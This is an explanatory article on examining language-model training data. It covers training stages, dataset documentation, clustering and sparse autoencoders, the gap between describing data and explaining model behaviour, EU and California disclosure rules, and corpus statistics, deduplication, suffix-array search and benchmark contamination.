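# Exploring the training data of language models: what it reveals and what it cannot explain

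## What training-data exploration is and why it is said to make models transparent

Training-data exploration means examining the texts from which a language model learns. Researchers count words and phrases, search for passages, sort texts by topic, map them, label them and compare one collection with another. A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which word or piece of a word comes next; ChatGPT and Claude run on such programs. Developers choose a training procedure and a body of data, but no programmer writes the rules that the program follows, and the outcome can surprise them. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

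Exploring the training data is one way to address that gap. Some advocates hold that people who know the data will also find the model more transparent, because they can see what went into it and understand why it behaves as it does.

### How developers train a language model

Training has several stages, each with its own kind of data. Few developers publish all of it. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit, did so in 2025 when it released the Olmo 3 family of models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole sequence of stages.

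Pretraining is the first stage of training and uses by far the most text. The model receives a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the token that actually came next becomes a little more probable. In symbols, the algorithm lowers the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all positions t in the text. Olmo 3 was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. They came from Ai2's *Dolma 3 Pool*, which holds more than nine trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text.

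A record in a pretraining corpus is a document. TensorFlow's catalogue of datasets lists about 3.4 billion records for Dolma, an earlier corpus from the same institute. Each record has five fields: the text, an identifier, the source and two fields called "added" and "created". The records have no fields for a question, a model answer or a grade.

A model that has only gone through pretraining can continue a text but is an unreliable assistant. Supervised fine-tuning continues the same next-token training on requests paired with answers worth imitating. In Tülu 3, another Ai2 collection, each record is a list of messages, and Oumi's loader for the collection expects every message to have a role (who is speaking) and content (the words). This stage is much smaller than pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), an experiment that copies the Olmo 3 procedure, reports 2.1 million examples,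 about 302,000 of them from WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots.

Preference training uses comparisons between responses. NVIDIA's documentation page *nemo_rl.data.hf_datasets.dpo* describes records with three fields: a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. One common algorithm, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one. The word "preference" can mislead, because a record need not contain anyone's opinion. For the version of Olmo 3 that reasons at length before answering, the team took every chosen response from a model with 32 billion parameters and every rejected response from one with 0.6 billion, because they expected the larger model to usually do better.

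Reinforcement learning, the last stage, pairs each prompt with a way to check the answer. The model writes its own answers, a checker scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The Olmo 3 checker compares mathematics results with a reference answer, runs test cases on code, and uses a second language model to score open-ended conversation from 0 to 1. The reasoning version used about 105,000 prompts. Someone exploring such a dataset can see the prompts and the checks, but not the answers the model learns from, because the model writes those during training.

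| Stage | An invented record | What the algorithm does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | A web page about boiling eggs | Makes each next word of the page more probable |
| Supervised fine-tuning | "How long should I boil an egg?" with the answer "Seven minutes for a soft yolk" | Makes each next word of the answer more probable |
| Preference training | The same question with "Seven minutes" (chosen) and "It depends" (rejected) | Makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one |
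| Reinforcement learning | "Four eggs cost 1.20 euros. What do ten cost?" with the reference answer 3.00 | Scores the model's own attempts and makes the correct ones more probable |

The training stages overlap more than the table suggests. The Olmo 3 team added a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens between pretraining and fine-tuning, and deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in it. A habit that a model shows in conversation may therefore come from data that nobody classified as conversational.

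### From datasheets to tools for reading the data

Well before chatbots, researchers worried that people were training models on datasets they knew little about. The first remedy was to document the datasets. In 2018 Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements, which record, among other things, whose language a collection contains. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) borrowed an idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet giving its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Their questions fall into seven groups: motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing and labelling, uses, distribution, and maintenance. A dataset's creators explain who paid for it, whether it is a representative sample of something larger, and whether the people in it consented. In 2022 Mahima Pushkarna and two colleagues proposed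 data cards, which are structured summaries for a dataset's various readers.

This tradition continues. The European Open Source AI Index, which rates how open models are, checks for a datasheet, and *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) proposes adding a few questions about security. *Using Large Language Models to Enrich the Documentation of Datasets* (2024) automates part of the work, using a language model to extract details such as intended uses and collection methods. Gebru and colleagues had advised against automating datasheets because they thought the point of filling one in by hand was to make creators think about what they were doing while they could still change it.

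They were equally clear that a datasheet does not verify what a dataset contains. It records what the dataset's creators know, and they may not know much about billions of documents, or even tens of thousands of conversations. While preparing prompts for reinforcement learning, the Olmo 3 team counted character names in a set of 57,819 general samples. "Natsuki" appeared 1,284 times and "Monika" 1,243 times, because WildChat contains a lot of role-play. The team cut each character to at most ten instances. A datasheet includes a question about redundancies, but its author can answer it only after someone has counted them.

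The second strand of the history is the tools for exploring data in this way. A guide by Ai2 lists several: full-text search over C4, a large web corpus from Google; a search engine for ROOTS, a multilingual pretraining corpus; an explorer that filters fine-tuning datasets by source, licence and language; and a program that counts and compares attributes across several huge corpora. Search finds what a person already suspects, so analysts who want to notice something unexpected need a way to arrange texts by meaning. They mostly use embeddings, clusters and sparse autoencoders.

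### Embeddings, clusters and sparse autoencoders

An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred or more, that represents a text. Developers train a neural network to produce these lists so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. "How do I bake bread?" and "What oven temperature does a loaf need?" share almost no words, yet their embeddings should lie close together. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two lists u and v, u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), which equals 1 when they point the same way. To draw texts on a page, an analyst uses a projection, which reduces each list to two coordinates. A reader cannot interpret the individual numbers, and so can see that two texts are near each other but not whether they share a topic, a tone or only a format.

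A cluster is a group of texts that an algorithm puts together because their embeddings are close. In k-means, a common method, the analyst first picks the number of clusters, k. The algorithm places k centres among the embeddings, assigns each text to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its texts, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. If the analyst asks for fifteen clusters, the algorithm returns fifteen, whether or not the texts fall naturally into fifteen groups. Names such as "cooking" are added afterwards, based on each cluster's most typical words or a language model's suggestion.

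A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network designed to turn a model's internal state into numbers that can each be interpreted. It takes the state x on one token, converts it to a longer list a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), and reconstructs the original as x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec. The SAE learns the W's and b's, and σ is a simple non-linear function. Training penalises the SAE for using many entries of a at once, so only a few are active on any token, and each entry, or "feature", tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as mentions of dogs. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) name each feature by showing a language model ten phrases that activate it and ten that do not, and asking what the first ten have in common. To represent a whole document, they take each feature's highest value on any token. Their SAE has 65,536 features, about 61,500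 of which came with descriptions.

Jiang and colleagues obtain internal states by passing text through Llama 3.3 70B. They can use any text, regardless of which model wrote it or will later train on it. The resulting features therefore describe the text as Llama represents it, and a different model that trains on the same text may learn something else.

### The argument from data to transparency

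The case for exploration as a route to transparency has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Language models learn their behaviour from data.
2. The data have a structure that people can grasp.
3. Grasping that structure helps to explain the behaviour.
4. So exploring the data supports transparency.

Plenty of evidence supports the first premise. Barez and colleagues cite work from 2022 in which a model's success at arithmetic depended strongly on how often the relevant terms occurred in its pretraining data. They also cite experiments in which developers filtered hazardous information out of the data. The models did not acquire that information, and teaching it to them later took substantially more fine-tuning.

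In preference training, a formula shows how the data affect the model. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) starts from a known result about the model that such training aims to produce: π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β). Here π₀(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gives to response y after prompt x, r is a single score for how good the response is, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. With β = 1, one extra unit of reward multiplies a response's odds relative to another response by about 2.7. Because r is a single number, training can also reinforce anything that regularly accompanies preferred responses, such as length, headings or flattery. For this reason, Bhalla and colleagues complain that developers have "little visibility into what their data actually teaches models".

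But data are not the only cause of a model's behaviour. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which argues for studying how models develop during training, treats a model as the product of its data, objective, architecture and the course of its training run. Even the random numbers a run starts with can change high-level findings about the resulting model. So the first premise is true only in the sense that data influence behaviour without fully determining it.

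The second premise has two parts, one about texts and one about people. The evidence on texts comes from Jiang and colleagues, who ran their method on film descriptions with known genres and on answers that a model had written in known tones. They scored the five features that best separated each group, giving 1 for a match with the true difference, 0.5 for a related one and 0 for a miss. The average score was 0.75 for genres and 0.8 for tones. So the texts have structure, and software can recover a good part of it.

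Researchers test far less often whether people then understand the data better. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports two user studies of features and hypotheses drawn from the behaviour of AI agents in training. Some that looked interesting and helpful may have harmed people's understanding, although a subset did help with prediction. People's sense that they understand a dataset is therefore poor evidence that they do.

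De Dampierre, Mogoutov and Baumard (2024), in *Towards Transparency*, state the conclusion outright, writing that "data exploration is a key component of AI transparency & explainability". Their paper introduces Bunka, software that draws topic maps of text collections. They assume the third premise and test the textual half of the second by comparing the clusters that different embedding models produce and checking some automatic categories against a language model's judgement. They did not test the maps with readers, and they call for research into which parts of such a display help people make sense of data. In one experiment, which bears on the first premise, they used topics to select a sixth of a preference dataset, and a model trained on that subset scored better on most benchmarks than one trained on the full set. This shows that the choice of data affects performance, but they do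 not use a pattern from a map to explain something a trained model does.

Ai2's guide also assumes the third premise when it promises practitioners "a nuanced intuition for what is in the data, and therefore their model". Jiang and colleagues found one small case that supports the premise. In the data behind the Tülu 3 models, mathematics prompts in a special format went together with the phrase "I hope it is correct", and the trained model produced the phrase when it got such prompts. However, a stock phrase is about the easiest thing to match between data and behaviour. For anything less literal, whether the data explains the behaviour depends a good deal on what "explain" means.

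### Description, forecast and explanation

Statisticians have an older version of this problem. Shmueli (2011), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, separates description, prediction and causal explanation as aims of statistical modelling, and warns that researchers often conflate the last two. Applied to training data, the distinction gives three claims, each stronger than the last.

A description is a claim about what a dataset contains, and an analyst can check it against the dataset alone. A forecast is a claim, made before training, about what training on the dataset will do to a model, and an analyst can check it only against the trained model. An explanation is a claim about why a trained model behaves as it does. Claiming that certain data caused a behaviour implies that the behaviour would have been different without them, and the most direct way to test this is to change the data and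 train again.

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on 10,000 cooking questions with answers. An analyst groups them by topic and finds that 4,000 are about baking, 3,500 about soups and stews, and 2,500 about vegetables. A chef checks a sample and finds that 97 per cent of its answers are sound. Both findings are true, so together they describe the data accurately.

The analyst then predicts that the model will get better at cooking questions and otherwise stay the same. After training, the model also answers questions about tenancy law and bereavement in numbered steps. Every answer in the dataset was a numbered list, which the map of topics did not show. A more careful description would have mentioned the lists, but the analyst still could not have told from it whether the model would use them for other subjects. All 10,000 records fit both "use numbered steps for recipes" and "use numbered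 steps" equally well, and the dataset has no records on other subjects that could distinguish the two. Which habit the model learns depends on its earlier training and on the settings of this run. Researchers call a change that extends beyond the subject of the data a side effect.

The explanation is also wrong. Users notice that the model recommends olive oil where most cooks would use butter. The analyst searches the dataset, correctly counts 2,300 answers that mention olive oil, and concludes that they caused the preference. But when the company removes those records and retrains from the same starting model, the preference is as strong as before, because the model had already learned it in pretraining.

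A forecast can also be accurate when no one can explain the result. The company might train twenty small models on datasets with different shares of numbered lists, fit a curve, and predict the result for a twenty-first quite accurately without knowing why lists spread. Biderman and colleagues make the general point that a curve fitted to past runs can predict a property correctly without identifying what drives it. The best-known forecasts in the field, the scaling laws, predict a model's pretraining loss from its size and computing budget, but they don't show what a particular document contributed.

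Developers have found that inspecting training data is an unreliable way to predict its effects. Olmo 3 got worse when Ettinger and colleagues fine-tuned it further on worked reasoning from Qwen3 32B, a capable model. It improved when they paired the same kind of material with much poorer responses and used the pairs for preference training. Reading the good answers alone would not have revealed this. In *Training Olmo 3 to Think and Code*, the engineer who led the coding work reports that, when training the model to reason at length, removing solutions that failed their tests often did harm. He suspects that the variety of reasoning mattered more than correctness, or that the filter had also removed the harder problems. The same filter did not have this effect for answers without visible reasoning. He advises trusting the results of training runs over an impression that some data do not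 look good.

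## Getting the data: open datasets, closed datasets and disclosure rules

An analyst needs the training texts to describe them or forecast their effects, and for most well-known models only the developer's staff have them. At the end of 2026, anyone can download and search the training data of a handful of models, mostly from non-profits and public research projects. For ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok, outsiders get a short summary at best. Many other models have public weights (the trained parameters) but unreleased data, so people can run them and study their internal states but can't read the texts they were trained on.

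### Models with public training data

Olmo 3 comes closest to complete openness because the data for every stage of its training is public. After midtraining, Ai2 used a collection called Dolci, which has a separate dataset for each of the three later stages, so an analyst can check whether the same kind of request appears in all of them.

Tülu 3, which Ai2 released in November 2024, is open only from fine-tuning onwards. Anyone can download its fine-tuning set of about 940,000 conversations and its preference sets, one of which has about 273,000 pairs. But Ai2 built the models on Llama 3.1, whose pretraining corpus Meta has not released. If a Tülu model has a habit that appears nowhere in the Tülu data, the habit may come from Llama's pretraining, but outsiders cannot check. Researchers have still used Tülu 3 to trace odd behaviour to its sources, and Dolci to test ways of screening data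 before training.

Some of the answers Ai2 used to train Olmo 3 came from Qwen3 32B, a model by the Chinese company Alibaba, which has not published Qwen's training data. Analysts can therefore read these answers but can't find out which training data gave Qwen this style.

"Open" also covers several arrangements, which Hugging Face's *Training Data Transparency in AI* described in 2023. Google released C4 as a script that rebuilds the corpus, which is practical for a well-funded laboratory but of little use to a journalist. EleutherAI, a non-profit, hosted its corpus, the Pile, ready to use. LAION, a dataset of captioned images, provides the text and links to the images, so users must download the images themselves. The full ROOTS corpus is available on request for particular research needs.

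Even when the texts are available, their labels may be wrong. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers from MIT and elsewhere, audited more than 1,800 text datasets on popular hosting sites, concentrating on fine-tuning data. MIT News' *Transparency is often lacking in datasets used to train large language models* reports that more than 70 per cent omitted some licence information and about half had information that contained errors. People often drop the original licence terms when they combine datasets into larger collections. The auditors traced datasets back to their original sources, which reduced the share with unspecified licences to around 30 per cent, and found that the correct licences were often stricter than those listed on the hosting sites. They also found that nearly all the dataset creators were in the global north. Searching or mapping the texts would not have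 revealed the licence problem, because a licence depends on where a text came from. Analysts who filter a collection by source or licence are therefore relying on labels that the audit found unreliable.

### What companies disclose

Large developers used to publish more about their training data. According to Hugging Face, Google went from the reproducible C4 dataset in 2019 to datasheets and some analysis for its 2021 and 2022 models, and then to a single sentence about the data for PaLM 2 in 2023. OpenAI likewise disclosed less about the data for GPT-4 than for GPT. Meta cut its description to a paragraph and a page of analysis for Llama 2, after a copyright lawsuit brought up its use of books3, a collection of books, to train the first Llama.

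*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Twelve indicators cover data acquisition, including the five largest sources of licensed, synthetic and user data. Five cover data properties: size, languages, subject areas, outside access, and whether someone else could replicate the dataset.

| Company | Data acquisition | Data properties |
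|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | 92% | 0% |
| Writer | 58% | 40% |
| Google | 33% | 0% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek | 17% | 20% |
| Amazon | 17% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% |
| Midjourney, Mistral, xAI | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 31% | 15% |

AI21 Labs scores very differently in the two columns because it tells the public a good deal about where its data come from but nothing about how much there is or what it covers. Releasing a model's weights doesn't guarantee much disclosure about its data. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all released the weights of the models that Wan and colleagues scored, but each got one point out of five for data properties, for stating the size of its data.

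The average score across all 100 indicators fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40. The two averages are hard to compare because the team rewrote many of the indicators and added new companies, and only seven companies submitted reports, down from 14 the year before. A safer conclusion is that data has been among the most opaque subjects in all three editions. The index leaves out non-profits, so Ai2 has no score. The team gathered most of its information in May and June 2025, before the EU and California rules took effect, so the scores mainly show what companies disclosed voluntarily.

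### The EU's public summary

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish "a sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training". On 24 July 2025, the European Commission issued the template they must use. Its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes the template as a "common minimal baseline".

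The six-page form has three parts. The first identifies the provider and the model and broadly describes the kinds of data used. The second lists sources under six headings: public datasets, private datasets, crawled and scraped pages, user data, synthetic data, and anything else. The third covers how the provider dealt with limits on text and data mining and removed illegal content.

The disclosures give only modest detail. Providers report the amount of text by choosing one of three ranges, and the middle one covers one billion to ten trillion tokens. Olmo 3's corpus of 5.9 trillion tokens would fall in the same range as one nearly six thousand times smaller. For crawled pages, providers list the top tenth of domain names by amount of content, with a lighter rule for small companies.

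The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for summaries in January 2026. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI, but did find four from smaller developers and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. They scored all five against 242 criteria.

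The Swiss AI Initiative's summary for its Apertus models scored highest, with 93 per cent for transparency and 97 per cent for usefulness. Microsoft's document for Phi-4 scored lowest, with 33 and 25 per cent. Microsoft answered a question about whether it had used public data by saying that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". However, Microsoft never called the document a public summary, and Phi-4 is old enough to fall under the 2027 deadline.

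These grades measure how well a provider filled in the form, not how much a reader learns about the data. Bria AI scored 87 and 95 per cent for a model trained only on licensed material. The form requires less information about licensed data, as Slaughter and May's *Just in time EU AI Office publishes template for summarising GPAI training* notes, so Bria had little to fill in.

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that it can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). These powers may let regulators learn more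 than the public, because most of the documentation the Act requires is confidential.

### California's AB 2013

California's law, AB 2013, has no standard form. It lists twelve topics, which the newsletter Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, sets out. A developer must post a "high-level" summary that covers:

- the sources or owners of the datasets, and what the data do for the system
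- the number of data points and their types
- whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets, and whether they contain material under copyright or other intellectual property rights
- whether they include personal information or aggregate consumer information
- any cleaning or processing, and the reason for it
- when the developer collected the data, and when it first used them
- whether it used synthetic data

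California enacted the law in September 2024, and the first deadline was 1 January 2026. It covers systems released since the start of 2022, including free ones, but exempts some security, aviation and defence systems. It sets no penalties of its own and would probably be enforced through the state's Unfair Competition Law.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued days before the deadline. It argues that the law compels speech in breach of the First Amendment, is too vague, and takes its property by forcing it to disclose trade secrets. California replies that the required disclosures are factual statements about a product. On 4 March 2026 District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues, because xAI had not shown it was likely to win. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November, and Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where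 the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not ruled by 28 November, so the disclosure duty still applies. Lawfare, a legal publication, expects the case to influence how courts treat other AI transparency laws.

OpenAI and xAI have both posted summaries, but they contain little detail. OpenAI describes the data for all its systems together, so readers can't tell one model's data from another's. It lists broad sources: public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It also says that collection began around 2018.

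### What an analyst can do with a summary

Bielik v3 11B Instruct is a Polish model made by the open project SpeakLeash. Its EU summary is a fair test because SpeakLeash seems to have filled it in willingly. Blankvoort and colleagues gave the summary 88 per cent for transparency and 71 per cent for usefulness. It identifies Bielik as a fine-tuned version of a Mistral model, describes data from Polish and EU legal and administrative sources, and mentions Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian, two regional languages of Poland.

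That is enough for an analyst to list the kinds of source and to guess that the model should handle Polish administrative prose and perhaps a little Kashubian. The analyst can then test this guess on the model. The Kashubian Wikipedia is public, so the analyst can also download and search it, although the copy may differ from the filtered version SpeakLeash used.

Source shares can't be worked out from the form, since a tick in a size band doesn't show how much of the total was Wikipedia and how much was law. SpeakLeash lost marks for referring readers to separate papers for details of the public datasets. Searching the training set for a phrase, counting duplicates, drawing a map and comparing chosen with rejected answers all require the texts. Without them, an analyst who got a strange reply from Bielik couldn't look for similar examples in the training data. The summary also gives little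 information about the pretraining data of the Mistral model on which Bielik is built, and Mistral scored zero on both data measures in the transparency index.

A summary of the training data supports a coarse description and can suggest a forecast, but it offers almost nothing for checking an explanation.

### The case for and against fuller release

People want more access to training data for several practical reasons. Hugging Face points out that people who want a company to delete their personal data must first know that the company has it. Authors who opt out of data mining need a way to check whether developers respect the opt-out. Researchers need to know whether a model's test questions were in its training data, because such overlap inflates scores. None of the 13 companies in the index adequately discloses this overlap. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a brief supporting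 California's law, makes the broader accountability argument that a few large companies control what the public can know about systems that increasingly shape online life.

Companies most often answer that the data are a trade secret. xAI calls its datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public" in its complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It later argued that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what to collect. That is plausible for an unusual source or a carefully built preference dataset, but much less so for "public internet data". California's lawyers say xAI has not identified a specific secret that the law would force it to publish. IBM earned every point for data in the index, which shows that a company can disclose this much and stay in business. But IBM sells mainly to other companies,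 so its example may not reassure a company racing to build the most capable chatbot.

Developers can raise two copyright objections to disclosing their training data. The weaker one is that disclosure invites lawsuits. This fear is reasonable, since Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, but a rights-holder would call it the best argument for disclosure. The stronger one is that a developer may have no right to republish the works in its corpus, even if it was entitled to train on them. Publishing only a list of works would avoid this problem, and AB 412, a bill before California's legislature in June 2026, would require developers to identify the copyrighted works they used. Techdirt's *California's AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) objects that the information needed to do this often does not exist. Web pages seldom come with a reliable record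 of who owns what, and the licence audit found large gaps even in datasets that people had deliberately compiled and shared.

Privacy is the strongest objection to releasing prompt datasets. WildChat's users agreed to let researchers publish their conversations, but most people who confide in a commercial chatbot have not, and removing their names would not always hide who they are. The risk of misuse is narrower and justifies withholding particular files rather than a whole corpus. For example, a list of crawled sites could show an attacker where to plant text for the next model to learn from, and a developer that writes requests about weapons to train refusals has good reason to keep those requests private.

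Most of these objections apply to unrestricted publication, but data can also be shared in more limited ways. The ROOTS search tool shows short extracts and redacts potentially sensitive information. A membership test for The Stack, a collection of computer code, lets people check whether a given string is in the data without browsing the rest. A company could also give vetted researchers access to a preference dataset that it would never post online. In the 2025 index, none of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI earned the point for giving a third party direct access to their training data.

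## Counting and searching a pretraining corpus

A pretraining corpus is too large for a person to read. C4, Google's web corpus, holds about 154 billion tokens, and someone reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need more than 1,100 years to read it. Olmo 3's corpus is nearly forty times larger. Analysts therefore start by using a computer to count things in every document and search for particular strings.

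Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's in My Big Data?*, counted and searched ten corpora totaling more than 35 terabytes of text. Their counting program splits a corpus among many processors, which tally their shares and then combine the results. For searching they used Elasticsearch, which stores a list of the documents containing each word. The counts for C4 took about 47 hours on one large rented machine and cost about $443, excluding the search engine. The table gives some of their results. The last two columns show the share of documents in which a word list or a trained classifier found toxic language.

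| Corpus | Contents | Tokens (billions) | Exact duplicates | Toxic by word list | Toxic by classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText | Web pages | 8 | 0% | 13.8% | 16.5% |
| C4 | Web pages | 154 | 0% | 0.01% | 5.8% |
| mC4-en | Web pages | 2,703 | under 0.1% | 0.2% | 6.1% |
| OSCAR | Web pages | 476 | 38% | 9.0% | 9.6% |
| The Pile | Mixed sources | 286 | 66% | 7.7% | 8.3% |
| RedPajama | Mixed sources | 1,024 | 49% | 7.9% | 10.3% |
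| S2ORC | Academic papers | 60 | 33% | 16.6% | 10.5% |
| peS2o | Academic papers, cleaned | 44 | 0.4% | 17.0% | 9.6% |
| LAION-2B-en | Image captions | 30 | 54% | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| The Stack | Computer code | 1,526 | 0.1% | 1.9% | 1.2% |

### Sources, dates and languages

Many web corpora keep each page's address, which makes it easy to count how much text came from each site. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, did this for C4, which Google built from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. To their surprise, Google's patent site contributed more tokens than any other website, and US military sites contributed almost 34 million. The ranking depends on the unit, though. When Elazar and colleagues counted pages instead of tokens, the New York Times came first, presumably because patents are long.

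Part of C4's English text was produced by software. More than a tenth of its patents came from patent offices that require a language other than English, and Google translates such patents by machine. Some of the older ones had first been converted from scanned paper by optical character recognition, which introduces spelling errors and drops words.

Dates and places are harder to establish, because a web page seldom has a reliable record of either. Dodge and colleagues used the date the Internet Archive first saved a page to estimate that 92 per cent of C4 was written between 2011 and 2019. The Archive may first save a page many months after it was written, and it had saved only about 65 per cent of the pages. To estimate where pages came from, the researchers looked up the locations of the web servers. The United States hosted 51.3 per cent of the pages, and India hosted only 3.4 per cent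 as many as that, despite having tens of millions of English speakers. Many sites rent servers abroad, so this is weak evidence about where the writers live.

Analysts usually find language shares by running a classifier on every document. By this measure, about 97 per cent of RedPajama, an open imitation of the data behind Meta's first Llama model, is English. The remaining 3 per cent is some 28 million documents, although the classifier will have mislabelled some of them. Small shares matter when researchers test how well a model handles a language supposedly absent from its training data. The official description of the ROOTS corpus lists 46 human languages. When Piktus, Akiki and colleagues searched the corpus for *The ROOTS Search Tool* (2023), they found Danish and Ukrainian, which are not on the list.

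### Lengths, repeated phrases and duplicates

The distribution of document lengths in a large corpus should be smooth, and a spike usually means that a program generated or truncated the documents. Nearly 1 per cent of the documents in the Pile are exactly 8,194 characters long. Elazar and colleagues traced them to a collection of mathematics problems truncated at that length. In C4, they traced spikes to pages from a telephone number lookup site that were identical except for the number.

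The most frequent ten-token sequences also include a lot of junk text. Ten question marks in a row occur about nine million times in C4, and leftover text from blog comment forms is among the most common sequences in OSCAR.

A program can find whole documents that occur more than once by hashing them, which avoids comparing the roughly 67 quadrillion possible pairs among C4's 365 million documents. A hash function turns a text of any length into a number of fixed length. The same text always gives the same number, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. The program goes through the corpus once, computes each document's hash and checks whether that hash has already occurred. Elazar and colleagues used a function called MD5, whose hashes are 16 bytes each. All the hashes for C4 fit into about six gigabytes of memory, whereas the texts themselves would take over 800.

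Two different texts can have the same hash, which is called a collision. Collisions are extremely unlikely with hashes as long as MD5's, but they matter when a program uses a smaller table to save memory. Elazar and colleagues estimated how many distinct words a corpus contains by marking one slot in a table for each word's hash and counting the marked slots. Their figure for The Stack, 4,294,966,820, is only 476 short of 2³², the number of values a 32-bit hash can take. The table had almost certainly filled up, so the true number may be far higher.

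Elazar and colleagues were surprised that about half the documents in RedPajama and in LAION's English captions were duplicates. The Pile has even more, but its creators deliberately included some sources several times. OSCAR's most common document, with 1.8 million copies, is a notice telling visitors to register before they log in. Many of OSCAR's other common duplicates are automatic messages from websites that blocked the crawler. The work helped Ai2's team build Dolma by exposing bugs in their program for removing duplicates.

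Exact hashing misses documents that are almost the same. For example, peS2o is a cleaned version of S2ORC, but the two corpora have no identical documents because their creators formatted the papers differently. The usual way to find such documents is MinHash, which Andrei Broder devised in the 1990s to find near-duplicate web pages. It treats a document as a set of short overlapping word sequences and defines the similarity of two sets A and B as J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, the number of sequences they share divided by the number that occur in either.

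The program hashes every sequence in a document and keeps only the smallest hash. Every sequence in the two documents is equally likely to have the smallest hash, and the two minimums match only if that sequence occurs in both. The probability of a match is therefore J. Repeating this with 100 hash functions gives each document a list of 100 numbers, and the share of numbers that match estimates J. If two telephone pages have 100 sequences each and share 90, then J = 90/110, and about 82 of the 100 numbers should match. The analyst still has to decide how similar two documents must be to count as duplicates.

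### How an index answers a count query

*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) counts how often a phrase occurs by using a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. This avoids scanning trillions of tokens for every question, which would be far too slow, and keeping a table of all possible phrases, which would be too large to store.

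Their example is the string "aabaca". Numbering the positions from 0 and sorting the text that starts at each one gives:

| Place in the list | Text from this position onwards | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 5 |
| 2 | aabaca | 0 |
| 3 | abaca | 1 |
| 4 | aca | 3 |
| 5 | baca | 2 |
| 6 | ca | 4 |

The suffix array is the last column. Entries that begin with the same letters form one block, so the program only needs to find where the block starts and ends. The entries beginning with "a" occupy places 1 to 4, so "a" occurs four times. To find each boundary, the program looks at the middle of the list, discards the half that cannot contain the boundary, and repeats. For RedPajama, the list has 1.4 trillion entries, and finding each boundary takes about 40 steps. Infini-gram counts a phrase in this corpus in under 20 milliseconds on average, however long or common the phrase is.

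Liu and colleagues indexed five trillion tokens from four corpora. OLMoTrace, Ai2's tool for matching a model's output with its training data, relies on the same kind of index. The index is large, because each token needs two bytes for itself and five for its entry in the suffix array. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduced the index to 44 per cent of the size of the text with a structure that geneticists use to search DNA. This structure keeps the text in a compressed, rearranged form, stores only every 32nd entry of the suffix array and works out the others when it needs them. Xu, Liu and colleagues indexed 46 terabytes this way, but searches are slower, and counting the occurrences of a 1,000-character string can take 25 seconds.

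### Test questions in the training data

Xu and colleagues used their index to look for benchmarks, the standard sets of questions developers use to compare models. They cut each question into overlapping 50-character pieces and called the question "dirty" if at least 80 per cent of the pieces appeared in the corpus.

In DCLM-baseline, a filtered web corpus of 17 terabytes, 27.7 per cent of the sampled questions from MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, were dirty, as were 40.1 per cent of those from SQuAD, a reading test. Newer benchmarks start clean but can become dirty later. None of the 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition appeared in DCLM-baseline, but three appeared in a web crawl from January 2025.

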